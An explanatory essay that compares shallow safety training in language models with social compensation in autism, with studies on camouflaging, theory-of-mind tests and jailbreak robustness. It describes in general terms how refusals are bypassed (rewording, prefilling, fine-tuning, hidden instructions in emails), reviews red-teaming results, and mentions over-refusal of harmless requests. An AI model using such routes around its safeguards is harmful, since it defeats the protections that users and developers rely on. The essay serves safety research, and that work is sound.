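# Shallow safety training in language models compared with social compensation in autism

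## Social compensation in autism and safety training in language models

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that affects social communication and involves repetitive behaviour or closely focused interests. It varies greatly from person to person. Many autistic people find it hard to work out quickly what someone else thinks or wants. Some still come across much as non-autistic people do, at least for a while, because they have learned to make eye contact deliberately, rehearse topics before a party, or copy the manner of someone popular. Psychologists call this compensation when social behaviour improves but the underlying difficulty persists.

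Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, some of it harmful. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and give acceptable answers. This training works well in ordinary use, but a model that reliably refuses a request may comply when the request is reworded, or after brief further training on a few examples. Several researchers explain these failures by saying that safety training changes surface patterns in a model's answers but leaves much of what underlies them unchanged.

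The two cases are broadly similar, since in both an observer may learn little from good behaviour about what produces it. But such similarities are easy to find, and the clinical account is useful for thinking about language models only if it predicts which failures occur better than the simple expectation that any trained system does worse on unfamiliar material. Checking this requires some terms from each field.

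### Theory of mind, camouflaging and masking

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people think, want or believe. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives the example of a friend who remarks that it is a bit hot when you are near a closed window. You understand that she would like you to open it. The term dates from 1978, and psychologists have since built dozens of tests for the ability. Explicit tests ask a person what a character in a story or film believes. Implicit tests measure the ability without asking, for example by tracking the person's eyes to see whether the person anticipates where a character with a mistaken belief will look.

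Difficulty with theory of mind has long been used to explain the social features of autism, though it is not part of the definition. Nel, Spedding and Malcolm-Smith (2025), in *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies*, stress that when an autistic and a non-autistic person meet, each has to work to understand the other. The non-autistic person usually has more social power, so the autistic person does most of this work.

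The difficulty lies in learning to show care for others, not in feeling it. In *Putting on My Best Normal*, a survey of 92 autistic adults by Hull, Petrides and colleagues (2017), a 45-year-old woman explained that people take her lack of non-verbal signals for hostility or indifference, "so I have to act the good will that I genuinely feel".

Of those 92 adults, 86 said they camouflage. Camouflaging is the broad term for the strategies autistic people use to appear non-autistic, and Hull and colleagues found two main parts to it. Masking means hiding autistic characteristics, such as repetitive movements that calm the person, or presenting a persona. Compensation means using explicit strategies to fill gaps in social communication. Participants described forcing eye contact, following a rule to ask the other person questions, and rehearsing whole conversations.

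Researchers have not agreed on how to use these terms. Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley (2026), in *Camouflaging and autism*, reviewed 389 studies and found that 59.1% used several of the terms interchangeably. A prominent definition now adds a third part, assimilation, for strategies that help a person blend in. Arnold and colleagues also object to the word "compensation" because it implies a dysfunction that the person must get around, and because much of what it describes looks to them like ordinary social learning, which non-autistic children do too.

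### What Livingston and Happé mean by compensation

The fullest theoretical account is *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2017), by Livingston and Happé, two psychologists at King's College London. They based their model on dyslexia because researchers can measure the difficulty underlying it separately from reading itself. That difficulty is in phonological processing, or handling the sounds that make up words. Some children with dyslexia read at a typical level by adulthood, but sensitive tasks, such as naming pictures quickly, still reveal their phonological difficulty. They also read more slowly than other people under time pressure or in loud background noise. They seem to compensate by reading in a different way, for example by relying on visual imagery or the meaning of the surrounding words.

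Livingston and Happé drew from this a working definition of compensation as the processes that improve how a neurodevelopmental condition shows in behaviour while a core difficulty persists in cognition, in the brain or in both. The definition requires the person's behaviour to be better than expected from their underlying cognitive profile.

Livingston and Happé illustrate compensation with weights and balloons. The weight is the underlying difficulty, the balloon is compensation, and the height at which they float is the observed behaviour. A heavy weight under a large balloon can float level with a light weight under a small one. Two people who seem alike in a clinic may therefore differ greatly in how hard they find it to understand others, and measuring behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. Livingston and Happé assume that the size of the balloon does not depend on the weight, but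 they concede that this may be wrong for some people, since a person may need insight into a difficulty before starting to compensate for it.

Compensation can also be shallower or deeper. Shallow compensation has been compared to a blind person's white stick, which helps the person avoid obstacles but does nothing else that vision does. Deep compensation has been compared to echolocation, in which a person uses echoes to build up the rich sense of the surrounding space that vision normally provides. In autism, deliberate eye contact is shallow because someone can learn to make it without being able to read anything in the other person's eyes. Laughing at a joke when others laugh is also shallow. Deep compensation would mean working out why the joke was funny, perhaps by carefully analysing details and remembering earlier conversations.

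Behaviour can improve without compensation. The underlying difficulty may resolve, which Livingston and Happé call genuine remediation, or the ability may develop late, which they call delayed maturation. They set out how the four possibilities should differ, using theory of mind as an example. One row refers to the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a structured assessment in which a trained observer rates autistic behaviour.

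| | Shallow compensation | Deep compensation | Genuine remediation | Delayed maturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | Good in structured settings such as the ADOS; falters in fast or ambiguous everyday situations | Good in structured and everyday settings | Good in structured and everyday settings | Good in structured settings; may falter where several sources of information must come together |
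| Theory of mind | Clear difficulty on sensitive tasks; logical reasoning may solve the explicit ones | No clear difficulty, but answers may take longer | No difficulty on explicit or implicit tasks | No clear difficulty, but slower and with less use of several cues at once |
| Brain | Patterns associated with autism persist | An atypical route, with extra effort or additional areas | Unknown; perhaps typical patterns with traces of early ones | Unknown; perhaps lasting differences in connectivity |
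| Genetics | High genetic likelihood of autism, plus a tendency to good general cognitive skills | Same as for shallow compensation | Lower genetic likelihood of autism than in people who compensate | Lower genetic likelihood of autism than in people who compensate |
| Other signs | Effortful; breaks down under stress; may harm mental health | Perhaps early signs of autism; mental health may not suffer | No more effort than for non-autistic people | Skills appear in the usual order, but late |

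Livingston and Happé call these distinctions hypothetical and in need of empirical testing. When they wrote, nobody had studied compensation directly, although existing findings fitted parts of the first column. Researchers later measured compensation in autistic adolescents. The deep column is the most speculative. Livingston and Happé knew of no research on whether autistic people use detailed perception or exact memory to understand other minds.

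One of their remarks about the ADOS is important for language models. The assessment takes place one to one, in a quiet room, with a trained researcher who structures the conversation. This may be close to the best possible setting for compensation, so someone who does well there may not do as well in a crowded canteen.

### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program selects one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If $x$ is the user's request and $y$ the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

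$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. Each token therefore depends on both the request and the answer so far.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, produces a base model. The model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and the training process adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* describes how erratically base models behave. They continue text in whatever way is plausible, so they may respond to a factual question by repeating it or writing variations on it, and they have no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

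Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses and on people's preferences among several responses. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Safety training is the part of this work that concerns harm. Its most visible result is the refusal, in which the model declines a request, usually opening with a stock phrase such as an apology. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens and so takes more time.

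A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. In prefilling, whoever runs the model writes the opening tokens of its answer, and the model continues from there. For example, a model whose answer already begins "Dear Sir or Madam" will go on to write a formal letter. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A company might use it to teach a model its house style.

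Researchers usually report damage to safety as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack or change. The baseline is the model's rate when the same requests are put plainly, without an attack. This baseline test is the field's closest equivalent to an ADOS session, since both are structured tests in familiar conditions.

### Two meanings of "shallow"

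Both fields distinguish shallow from deep, but they measure depth differently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow when training has changed a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. In the formula above, the early factors have changed and the later ones are nearly those of the base model. They call alignment deep when a model can recover and refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Depth in this sense is a position in the answer, whereas for Livingston and Happé it is how far a strategy reaches beneath behaviour, and whether it achieves the understanding that the behaviour seems to display.

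Developers could train a model to return to a stock refusal from any point in its answer. This training would be deep by Qi and colleagues' measure, but it might still be shallow by Livingston and Happé's if the model got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) still bases its formal definition of "shallow" on token position. Other writers come closer to the clinical use of the word. Millière calls current methods shallow because they reinforce dispositions to respond in certain ways without giving the model the ability to reason about conflicting norms. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that training on human feedback produces outward compliance but leaves a model's underlying partisan structure intact.

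As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the account of compensation in autism predicts how safety training fails. In related work, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT tests of theory of mind and emotion attribution in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, but they did not study refusals. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites research on autistic masking to support a rule that chatbots should not push neurodivergent users to act "normal".

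*Alignment Backfire* (2026) offers the closest clinical parallel, drawing on two decades of treating perpetrators of sexual violence. Some of them learn to write convincingly about the harm they did without becoming safer. This pattern should not be confused with compensation in autism, which concerns people who find others hard to read and is no evidence of bad intentions.

### Five predictions for language models

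Livingston and Happé wrote about people, not machines. Applying their account to language models yields five predictions. Each needs a stated result that would count against it, because a loose analogy can be made to fit almost any result.

The novelty prediction is based on the inflexibility of shallow strategies, which work poorly when a situation is new or its social cues are ambiguous. In the 28 studies that Nel and colleagues reviewed, autistic adults reported that prepared scripts helped little once a conversation took an unexpected turn. The prediction for models is that they will refuse requests like those in safety training but fail to refuse the same requests in an unfamiliar form or setting. A fair test keeps the harm constant, changes only the form, and checks that the model has understood the request in its new form. A sharp fall in refusals would support the prediction. The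 prediction would be wrong if refusals held steady across many unfamiliar forms, or failed just as often on familiar ones. Even a clear success would be modest evidence for the clinical account, since almost any theory of machine learning would predict some loss on unfamiliar inputs.

Compensation also uses general mental resources, such as attention and planning, in place of an automatic ability. Livingston and Happé therefore expect shallow compensation to break down under stress, anxiety or fatigue. Hull and colleagues' participants found camouflaging harder to keep up the longer an occasion lasted, and Nel and colleagues list large groups, distress and duration among the conditions that make it harder. This evidence is all self-reported but consistent.

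The load prediction is that a model's refusals, too, fail when resources are short. A language model does not get tired, so the nearest equivalents are a very long conversation, a second demanding task in the same request, or a tight limit on how much reasoning the model may write before it answers. Refusals should weaken under these conditions before the model's other skills do. If everything declines together, the result shows only that the task was hard, and if refusals do not weaken at all, the prediction has failed. If safety training used mostly short exchanges, a long conversation is unfamiliar as well as demanding, so separating load from novelty requires a comparison with an equally long but easy conversation.

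The probe prediction is the closest to the definition of compensation. It holds that a sufficiently sensitive measure will show a deficit behind good behaviour. Rapid picture naming reveals such a deficit in dyslexia, and eye movements can reveal one in autism. Livingston and Happé call for probes that do not depend on the symptoms, so that the person's strategies cannot help. To look past a model's trained refusals, researchers can compare its probabilities with the base model's token by token, examine its internal activity, or use prefilling to remove the usual opening of a refusal. The prediction gains support if these measures find a deficit in models whose ordinary answers look faultless, and loses support if good probes keep finding that safety training has changed the model throughout.

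However, someone convinced that a hidden deficit exists can always ask for a more sensitive probe, so the experimenter has to name the deficit and choose the measure beforehand. Naming the deficit is harder for a model than for a person, because a model's "underlying capacity" could mean recognising harm or having something like a motive to avoid it, and each needs its own probe.

Livingston and Happé expect deep compensation to work across more situations than shallow compensation and to withstand stress better, but to be slower. Self-reports only partly support this prediction. Some people in the studies that Nel and colleagues reviewed deduce what others feel by combining gesture, facial expression and context. They reach a real understanding this way, but slowly. The process is also tiring, and one person compared it to a computer "where you have to type every command in". Nel and colleagues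 found cognitive strategies especially hard to sustain, which seems to conflict with the prediction that deep compensation withstands stress.

In models, a method would support the depth prediction if it made refusals hold in many settings but needed extra computation for every answer, for example because the model reasons at length about the request. A method that worked as broadly without the extra computation would look more like genuine remediation. If methods that slow down answers turned out to be as brittle as quick ones, the link between depth and robustness would be in doubt. The prediction concerns the time taken to answer, so a method that makes training more expensive but leaves answers as fast as before does not meet it.

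Finally, the ability prediction is that general ability helps hide the deficit. Higher IQ in childhood is among the strongest predictors of what clinicians call a good outcome in autism, and verbal ability in particular may help a person reason through explicit tests of theory of mind. Livingston and Happé suggest that intellectual ability supports compensation, but they also consider the reverse, that early compensation allows more social learning and so raises IQ.

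If the same pattern holds for language models, more capable models should do better on ordinary refusal tests but show just as large a deficit on sensitive probes. If the probe results improved in step with the refusals, greater capability would be reducing the deficit rather than hiding it. Comparing old models with new ones cannot distinguish these possibilities, because newer models are usually more capable and usually have more safety training. A cleaner test would compare models of different sizes from one family, all with the same safety training.

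## Autistic adolescents with good social behaviour and poor theory of mind

Measuring compensation requires scores for both social behaviour and theory of mind. For *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018) collected both from 136 autistic adolescents. They wanted to know how adolescents with good social behaviour despite poor theory of mind differ from those with similarly poor theory of mind and worse social behaviour.

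### How the study formed its groups

The 112 boys and 24 girls, aged 10 to 15, belonged to a population-based twin study in the UK. 101 met the criteria for autism, and 35 had milder characteristics called the broader autism phenotype. Some had never received a diagnosis, which is useful because the people who compensate best are probably the least likely to see a clinician.

The theory of mind test was the Frith-Happé animations. In each of four short films, one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels, and the viewer describes what happened. Raters gave each description two points if it recognised the key mental state, one if it missed the critical point and none if it was inaccurate, so scores ran from 0 to 8. The triangles have no faces or voices, and learned social strategies such as making eye contact or asking rehearsed questions don't help the viewer understand them.

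The researchers measured social behaviour with the social items of the ADOS, on which a lower score means fewer visible autistic characteristics. They left out the items on repetitive behaviour, which probably has other cognitive causes.

They then split the sample twice, by theory of mind and by social behaviour. A theory of mind score above 4 counted as good, because 4 was the median among 75 non-autistic adolescents of similar age, IQ and social background. A social ADOS score of 7 or lower counted as good, because 7 was the median among the autistic participants. "Good" social behaviour therefore means good compared with the other autistic participants. The two splits produced four groups, whose average scores were as follows.

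| | High compensation (42 people) | Low compensation (40) | "Deep compensation" (34) | "Unknown" (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (higher is better) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Social ADOS (lower is better) | 4.4 | 12.1 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Full-scale IQ | 94.6 | 85.5 | 101.9 | 97.1 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 83.5 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Anxiety, self-reported | 31.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 23.2 |
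| Anxiety, reported by parents | 26.7 | 24.2 | 23.3 | 22.2 |

### Ability and anxiety in high compensators

The main comparison is between the first two columns. High compensators had a full-scale IQ about nine points higher than low compensators (p = .032, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the groups did not differ). They also did better on executive function, which includes planning, holding back a response and switching between rules (p = .022). The difference in executive function remained after the researchers adjusted for verbal IQ.

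Both abilities could plausibly help. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* points out that many strategies are rules people work out by reasoning, such as how long to hold eye contact, and that using them well requires monitoring the conversation and switching between strategies.

High compensators also reported more anxiety, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .054). Only 55 of the 82 adolescents supplied usable questionnaires. Their parents reported no such difference (p = .42). Livingston and colleagues suspect that parents underestimate anxiety in children who compensate well.

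A higher IQ might help anyone do well in an ADOS session, not only people who are compensating for a difficulty. To check, Livingston and colleagues made the same comparisons between the two groups with good theory of mind, whose ADOS scores also differed widely. They found no significant differences in IQ, executive function or anxiety. Their explanation is that IQ and executive function matter most when people cannot readily see what others mean and have to reason it out.

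The data support this argument better for executive function than for IQ. The executive function gap was 8.7 points among those with poor theory of mind and only 1.4 points among those with good theory of mind. The full-scale IQ gap varied less, from 9.1 points to 4.8, and the standardised difference in non-verbal IQ was slightly larger in the groups with good theory of mind. Those groups were small, and the study reports no direct test of whether the gaps differed.

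### Does the gap show compensation?

The researchers inferred compensation from the mismatch between two scores. They did not observe anyone using a strategy, and a mismatch can have other causes.

Livingston and colleagues argue that high compensators do not have a milder form of autism, since the two groups with poor theory of mind did not differ significantly in repetitive behaviour, attention to detail or how often their twin was also autistic. But the high compensators scored slightly better on the animations. Although this difference was not significant (p = .09), in standardised terms it was nearly as large as the difference in IQ, so they may have had slightly less difficulty with theory of mind to compensate for.

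Measurement error could also explain part of the IQ gap, without anyone compensating. The theory of mind test used only four animations, so some adolescents with good theory of mind will have scored poorly by chance. They would tend to do well on the ADOS and so be classed as high compensators. They would also tend to have higher IQs, as both groups with good theory of mind did. The executive function result is harder to explain this way, because high compensators scored at least as well as the groups with good theory of mind. Mixing in people from those groups could not have raised the high compensators' average above that of the groups themselves.

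The cut-off for "poor" theory of mind is also generous. It is the median of non-autistic adolescents, so about half of them would also count as poor. Of 67 non-autistic twins of the participants, 29 scored 4 or lower on the animations, and Livingston and colleagues suggest that some of these 29 may have been compensating for a hidden difficulty. But 29 out of 67 is no more than one would expect from any group of non-autistic adolescents.

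The data do not show that the 34 people in the "deep compensation" group were compensating. They showed good social behaviour and understood the triangles well, but so would autistic people who have no difficulty with theory of mind. Livingston and Happé had earlier suggested ways to tell these apart, such as timing people's answers or giving them a second task at the same time, but the 2018 study reports neither measure. It also used only one test of theory of mind, so someone in this group might still have struggled with a different one. The study's evidence for compensation therefore comes from people with a measured difficulty, and it leaves open whether deep compensation exists.

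Parents also rated the current social behaviour of high compensators as closer to typical than that of low compensators, which counts somewhat against the idea that high compensators rely on shallow strategies. Parents see their children in many settings, so they should have noticed less of a difference if the strategies worked only in a quiet room with a trained examiner.

Because the researchers tested everyone at one point in time, they could not establish what caused what. Good executive function, like a high IQ, may support compensation or partly result from it. The stress of compensating may make people anxious, or anxious people may try harder to fit in. Anxiety may also hide autistic characteristics during the ADOS.

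Longitudinal studies have not settled either question. In *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour*, young children's social autistic features predicted poorer everyday functioning later only when their general developmental skills were far below what is expected for their age. This fits the idea that general ability reduces the effect of a social difficulty, but an earlier study of nine-year-olds found the reverse, with a link only in children whose IQ was above 80. On mental health, *Camouflaging in autism* describes a longitudinal study in which people who camouflaged more at the start had fewer mental health difficulties later than those who camouflaged less. The effects were small, but they do not suggest that camouflaging steadily worsens mental health.

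Wood-Downie, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Sex/Gender Differences in Camouflaging in Children and Adolescents with Autism*, made a similar comparison in younger children. They measured social behaviour by how well each child took turns and cooperated on a shared drawing. Among children who were autistic or had many autistic traits, the 11 high compensators had an average IQ of 96.7, and the 12 low compensators had an average of 87.3. The gap was similar to that in the 2018 study, but with so few children it was not significant (p = .142). The theory of mind test also did not distinguish autistic from non-autistic children, so it may not have detected difficulties with theory of mind.

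### Discrepancy scores and the CAT-Q

Before the adolescent study, Lai, Lombardo and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and exploring camouflaging in men and women with autism*, had treated the gap as a continuous score. They tested 60 autistic adults without intellectual disability, using the ADOS for outward behaviour and two measures for what lay behind it. One was the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire on which people rate their own autistic traits. The other was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET), in which people judge a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes. After putting the scores $S$ on a common scale, they calculated two discrepancies:

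$$C_1 = S_{\text{AQ}} - S_{\text{ADOS}} \qquad\qquad C_2 = -S_{\text{RMET}} - S_{\text{ADOS}}$$

The eyes test has a minus sign before it because a high score on it means good ability. Lai and colleagues then combined the two into one camouflaging score, which is high when a person seems less autistic to an observer than their own report and test results suggest.

This score had no significant correlation with IQ (r = .14), which appears to contradict the 2018 study. But the participants had an average IQ of about 115, and none had an intellectual disability, so the study provides little evidence about people of lower ability. The eyes test also depends partly on vocabulary, so people with high verbal ability may do better on it. This would lower their discrepancy score and could hide a link between IQ and compensation. The 2018 design is less prone to this problem because it compares people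 with similar theory of mind scores.

Many other researchers ask people whether they camouflage. The standard questionnaire, the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q), has 25 statements about compensation, masking and assimilation. If discrepancy scores and the CAT-Q both measured camouflaging, people who scored high on one should score high on the other. Arnold and colleagues report in their review that the two measures correlate only weakly.

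*A comparison of self‐report and discrepancy measures of camouflaging* (Milner, Colvert and colleagues, 2022) studied 174 young adults from the same twin project as the adolescents. Scores on the CAT-Q questionnaire had almost no correlation with the gap between theory of mind and the ADOS (0.04), but correlated moderately with the gap between self-rated autistic traits and the ADOS (0.36), perhaps because people who notice their own autistic traits also notice their efforts to hide them. Milner and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire measures how much people try to camouflage, while discrepancy scores measure how well they succeed.

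Both methods have deeper problems. The CAT-Q correlated more strongly with social anxiety than with autistic traits in its original validation study and seven later ones. Arnold and colleagues found two studies in which non-autistic adolescents scored higher on masking than autistic ones. Discrepancy scores include the errors of every measure used to calculate them. They may also reflect a wish to make a good impression on an observer, which is not specific to autism.

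The claim that compensation becomes harder to sustain under strain comes mainly from self-reports, whereas the link with IQ and executive function comes from measuring compensation as a gap between test scores. These two kinds of evidence may concern partly different things, which limits how far they can be pooled.

### Do more capable models resist jailbreaks better?

The 2018 study is the main empirical basis for the ability prediction, which is that general ability hides a deficit without reducing it. Jailbreaks can serve as the sensitive probe for language models, although they show only that a refusal failed, not which ability was missing.

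The largest study seems to contradict the prediction. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings. The 29 target models rarely complied when given the same requests directly. Targets with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, were harder to jailbreak, and attack success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

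But this last detail weakens the objection. The strongest attackers were less capable than the best targets, so the result may reflect weak attackers more than sound defences. Skilled people can still bypass the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to attack models before and after release, and it reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests for every system it had tested.

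Models' capability is a weak predictor of their robustness when people carry out the attacks. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that scores on a difficult science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition and also reports little or no consistent relationship. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 272,000 attempts against 13 models in a later contest and found a weak, non-significant correlation (r = −0.31, p = .3). That contest tested a related weakness, in which a model obeys harmful instructions hidden in an email or web page, so its results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

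The evidence on model size, a cruder measure of capability, is no clearer. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no relationship between size and attack success in ten large models (ρ = −0.12). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a stronger trend in favour of larger models (ρ = −0.64), but it was not significant with only seven models.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of capability from that of safety effort, which developers rarely disclose in measurable form. Some evidence suggests that effort matters more. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their capability would predict, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The Llama 2 models among them also refused some harmless requests. AISI needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one system,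 but more than seven hours for another released six months later. It attributes such differences mostly to the resources companies put into their defences, which include separate monitoring systems as well as safety training.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of this confusion. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks succeeded less often against more capable Claude models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But newer versions are not always safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that one-shot persuasion worked on 0.7% of the prompts that Anthropic's Fable 5 answered and 9.5% of those that its successor, Fable 5.1, answered.

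Experiments that control the training directly give better evidence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. But when researchers trained models on examples of attacks, the training worked better on larger models. This counts against the ability prediction, because it suggests that capability helps safety training reduce the weakness rather than just hide it.

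The closest match to the clinical pattern comes from small models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), models trained on more text were better at refusing plainly worded requests (ρ = −0.49 with attack success) but no better at resisting two more sophisticated attacks (ρ = +0.14 and +0.15). Larger models were more vulnerable to some fluently written attacks, perhaps because their comprehension was better. This fits the ability prediction that ordinary behaviour improves while the weakness remains. But the models trained on more text may also have had more safety training, so the result is suggestive at best. Overall, present evidence does not support the ability prediction, and suggests that how a developer trains a model explains more about its resistance to jailbreaks than how capable the model is.

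## Autistic adults who pass spoken tests but do not anticipate others' actions

The adolescents in the 2018 study described the triangle films in their own words and had time to think about what they had seen. Verbal reasoning can help with explicit tests like this one, so these tests may miss some of the difficulty that compensation hides. Psychologists have tried to detect this difficulty with implicit tests, which record where people look when nobody has asked them a question.

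### From spoken questions to eye movements

The best-known explicit test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The tester asks where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know it was moved. *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of non-autistic children pass tasks like this by about age four, and half of autistic children by about nine. Many autistic adults pass but still find everyday conversation difficult. The test question may help them pass, since it shows them that Sally's belief matters and gives them time to work it out.

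In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra devised a version without words for two-year-olds. An actor sits behind a screen that has two windows, with a box in front of each. In a few familiarisation films, a puppet puts a ball in one of the boxes, both windows light up, a chime sounds, and the actor reaches through the nearer window to get the ball. The viewer learns that the light and the chime mean she is about to reach. The test film then goes as follows:

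1. The puppet puts the ball in the first box while the actor watches.
2. A phone rings behind the actor, and she turns away.
3. While her back is turned, the puppet moves the ball to the second box, then takes it out and leaves with it.
4. The actor turns back, the windows light up and the chime sounds.

The actor should still think the ball is in the first box, so a viewer who follows her belief will look at the first window before she moves. The puppet takes the ball away so that its real location does not attract the viewer's gaze. The stop at the second box also helps, because a viewer who just looks where the ball last was will look at the wrong window.

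Researchers usually turn these looks into a differential looking score. If $t_b$ is the time a viewer spends looking at the side that fits the actor's belief, and $t_o$ is the time spent on the other side, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_b - t_o}{t_b + t_o}$$

The score runs from 1 to −1, and 0 means no preference, which is what chance would produce.

In 2009, Senju and colleagues gave this test to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome (now diagnosed as autism) and 17 non-autistic adults with similar IQs. All 19 autistic adults passed the standard spoken false-belief tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly on harder spoken tests. But the autistic adults' average looking score was 0.00, compared with 0.42 for the non-autistic adults. Both groups had looked ahead correctly in the familiarisation films, so the autistic adults had understood the signal.

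Senju and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults did not spontaneously follow the actor's belief and may have learned to solve the spoken tasks by reasoning in words. But the groups did not differ significantly on one measure, which side they looked at first. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults and 8 of the 19 autistic adults looked first at the correct side.

### Does the test measure theory of mind?

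Each person in the 2009 study saw only one test film. People's eyes wander for many reasons, so a single trial is weak evidence about any one person's ability.

The study also lacked a matching film in which the actor's belief was true. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes pointed out that the results could therefore be explained without theory of mind. In what she calls submentalizing, simple processes of attention and memory produce what looks like an understanding of minds. On her account, the actor's turning head distracts non-autistic viewers, who then miss or forget what the puppet does with the ball. They look at the first window because they themselves think the ball is still there. Autistic viewers, she suggests, are less distracted and know that the ball has gone, but are less inclined to predict what people will do.

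Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, tested another simple explanation, that viewers look wherever the ball last was. They added a film in which the actor sees the puppet take the ball away, so she has no reason to reach for either box. Adults still looked longer at the box that had last held the ball (0.30), as this explanation predicts. But when the actor wrongly believed that the ball was in the first box, adults looked longer at the first box (0.38), which it does not predict. A separate experiment at the same university that year conflicted with this second result. Using more engaging films in which the puppet hides chocolate, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, found no reliable preference for the first box when the actor had the same kind of false belief (0.10).

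Attempts to repeat the original toddler study have not reproduced its result. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, showed the original films to 160 toddlers and found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the actor's actions. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues had to exclude 78% of their toddlers, mostly because the children had not looked at the correct window by the end of the familiarisation films. Only 6 of the remaining 17 looked first at the correct window in the test.

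Adults did better in the same study, with 36 of 54 looking first at the correct window, but the researchers had excluded more than half of the adults they tested. A much larger project used a simpler contrast, between an agent who knows something and one who does not. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues report that 703 adults directed their gaze differently in the two cases, while 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. The researchers left tests of false beliefs for later work.

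The failures with toddlers have little bearing on autistic adults. The mixed results with non-autistic adults are a bigger problem, because a low score in autistic adults is informative only if non-autistic adults reliably score higher.

### Matched films with true and false beliefs

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024) designed the study in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* to address these objections. They tested 32 autistic adults, with an average IQ of 121, and 30 non-autistic adults, with an average IQ of 120. Each person watched 32 test films instead of one. The researchers asked them only to watch carefully because questions would follow.

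The test films stopped before the actor reached for anything, so that viewers could not learn from her actions what to expect. In an earlier study with two trials, autistic and non-autistic adults differed on the first trial but not on the second, after they had seen which window the actor opened. By then, viewers could expect the same action again without considering what she believed.

The main comparison was between two nearly identical kinds of film. In both, the puppet hides the ball in a box, a doorbell rings and the actor turns away. In the true-belief film, the puppet returns the ball to the same box before the actor turns back, so she is still right about where it is. In the false-belief film, the puppet takes the ball away altogether. In another pair of films, the puppet moves the ball to the other box while the actor either watches or faces away.

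Participants also took the Strange Stories test, a demanding spoken test in which people read short stories and explain them using the characters' thoughts or feelings. The average results were as follows.

| | Non-autistic adults (30) | Autistic adults (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (out of 16) | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Looking score, familiarisation films | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Looking score, true belief, ball returned to its box | 0.32 | 0.14 |
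| Looking score, false belief, ball taken away | 0.19 | 0.07 (no different from chance) |
| Looking score, true belief, ball moved to other box | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Looking score, false belief, ball moved to other box | −0.10 (no different from chance) | −0.06 (no different from chance) |

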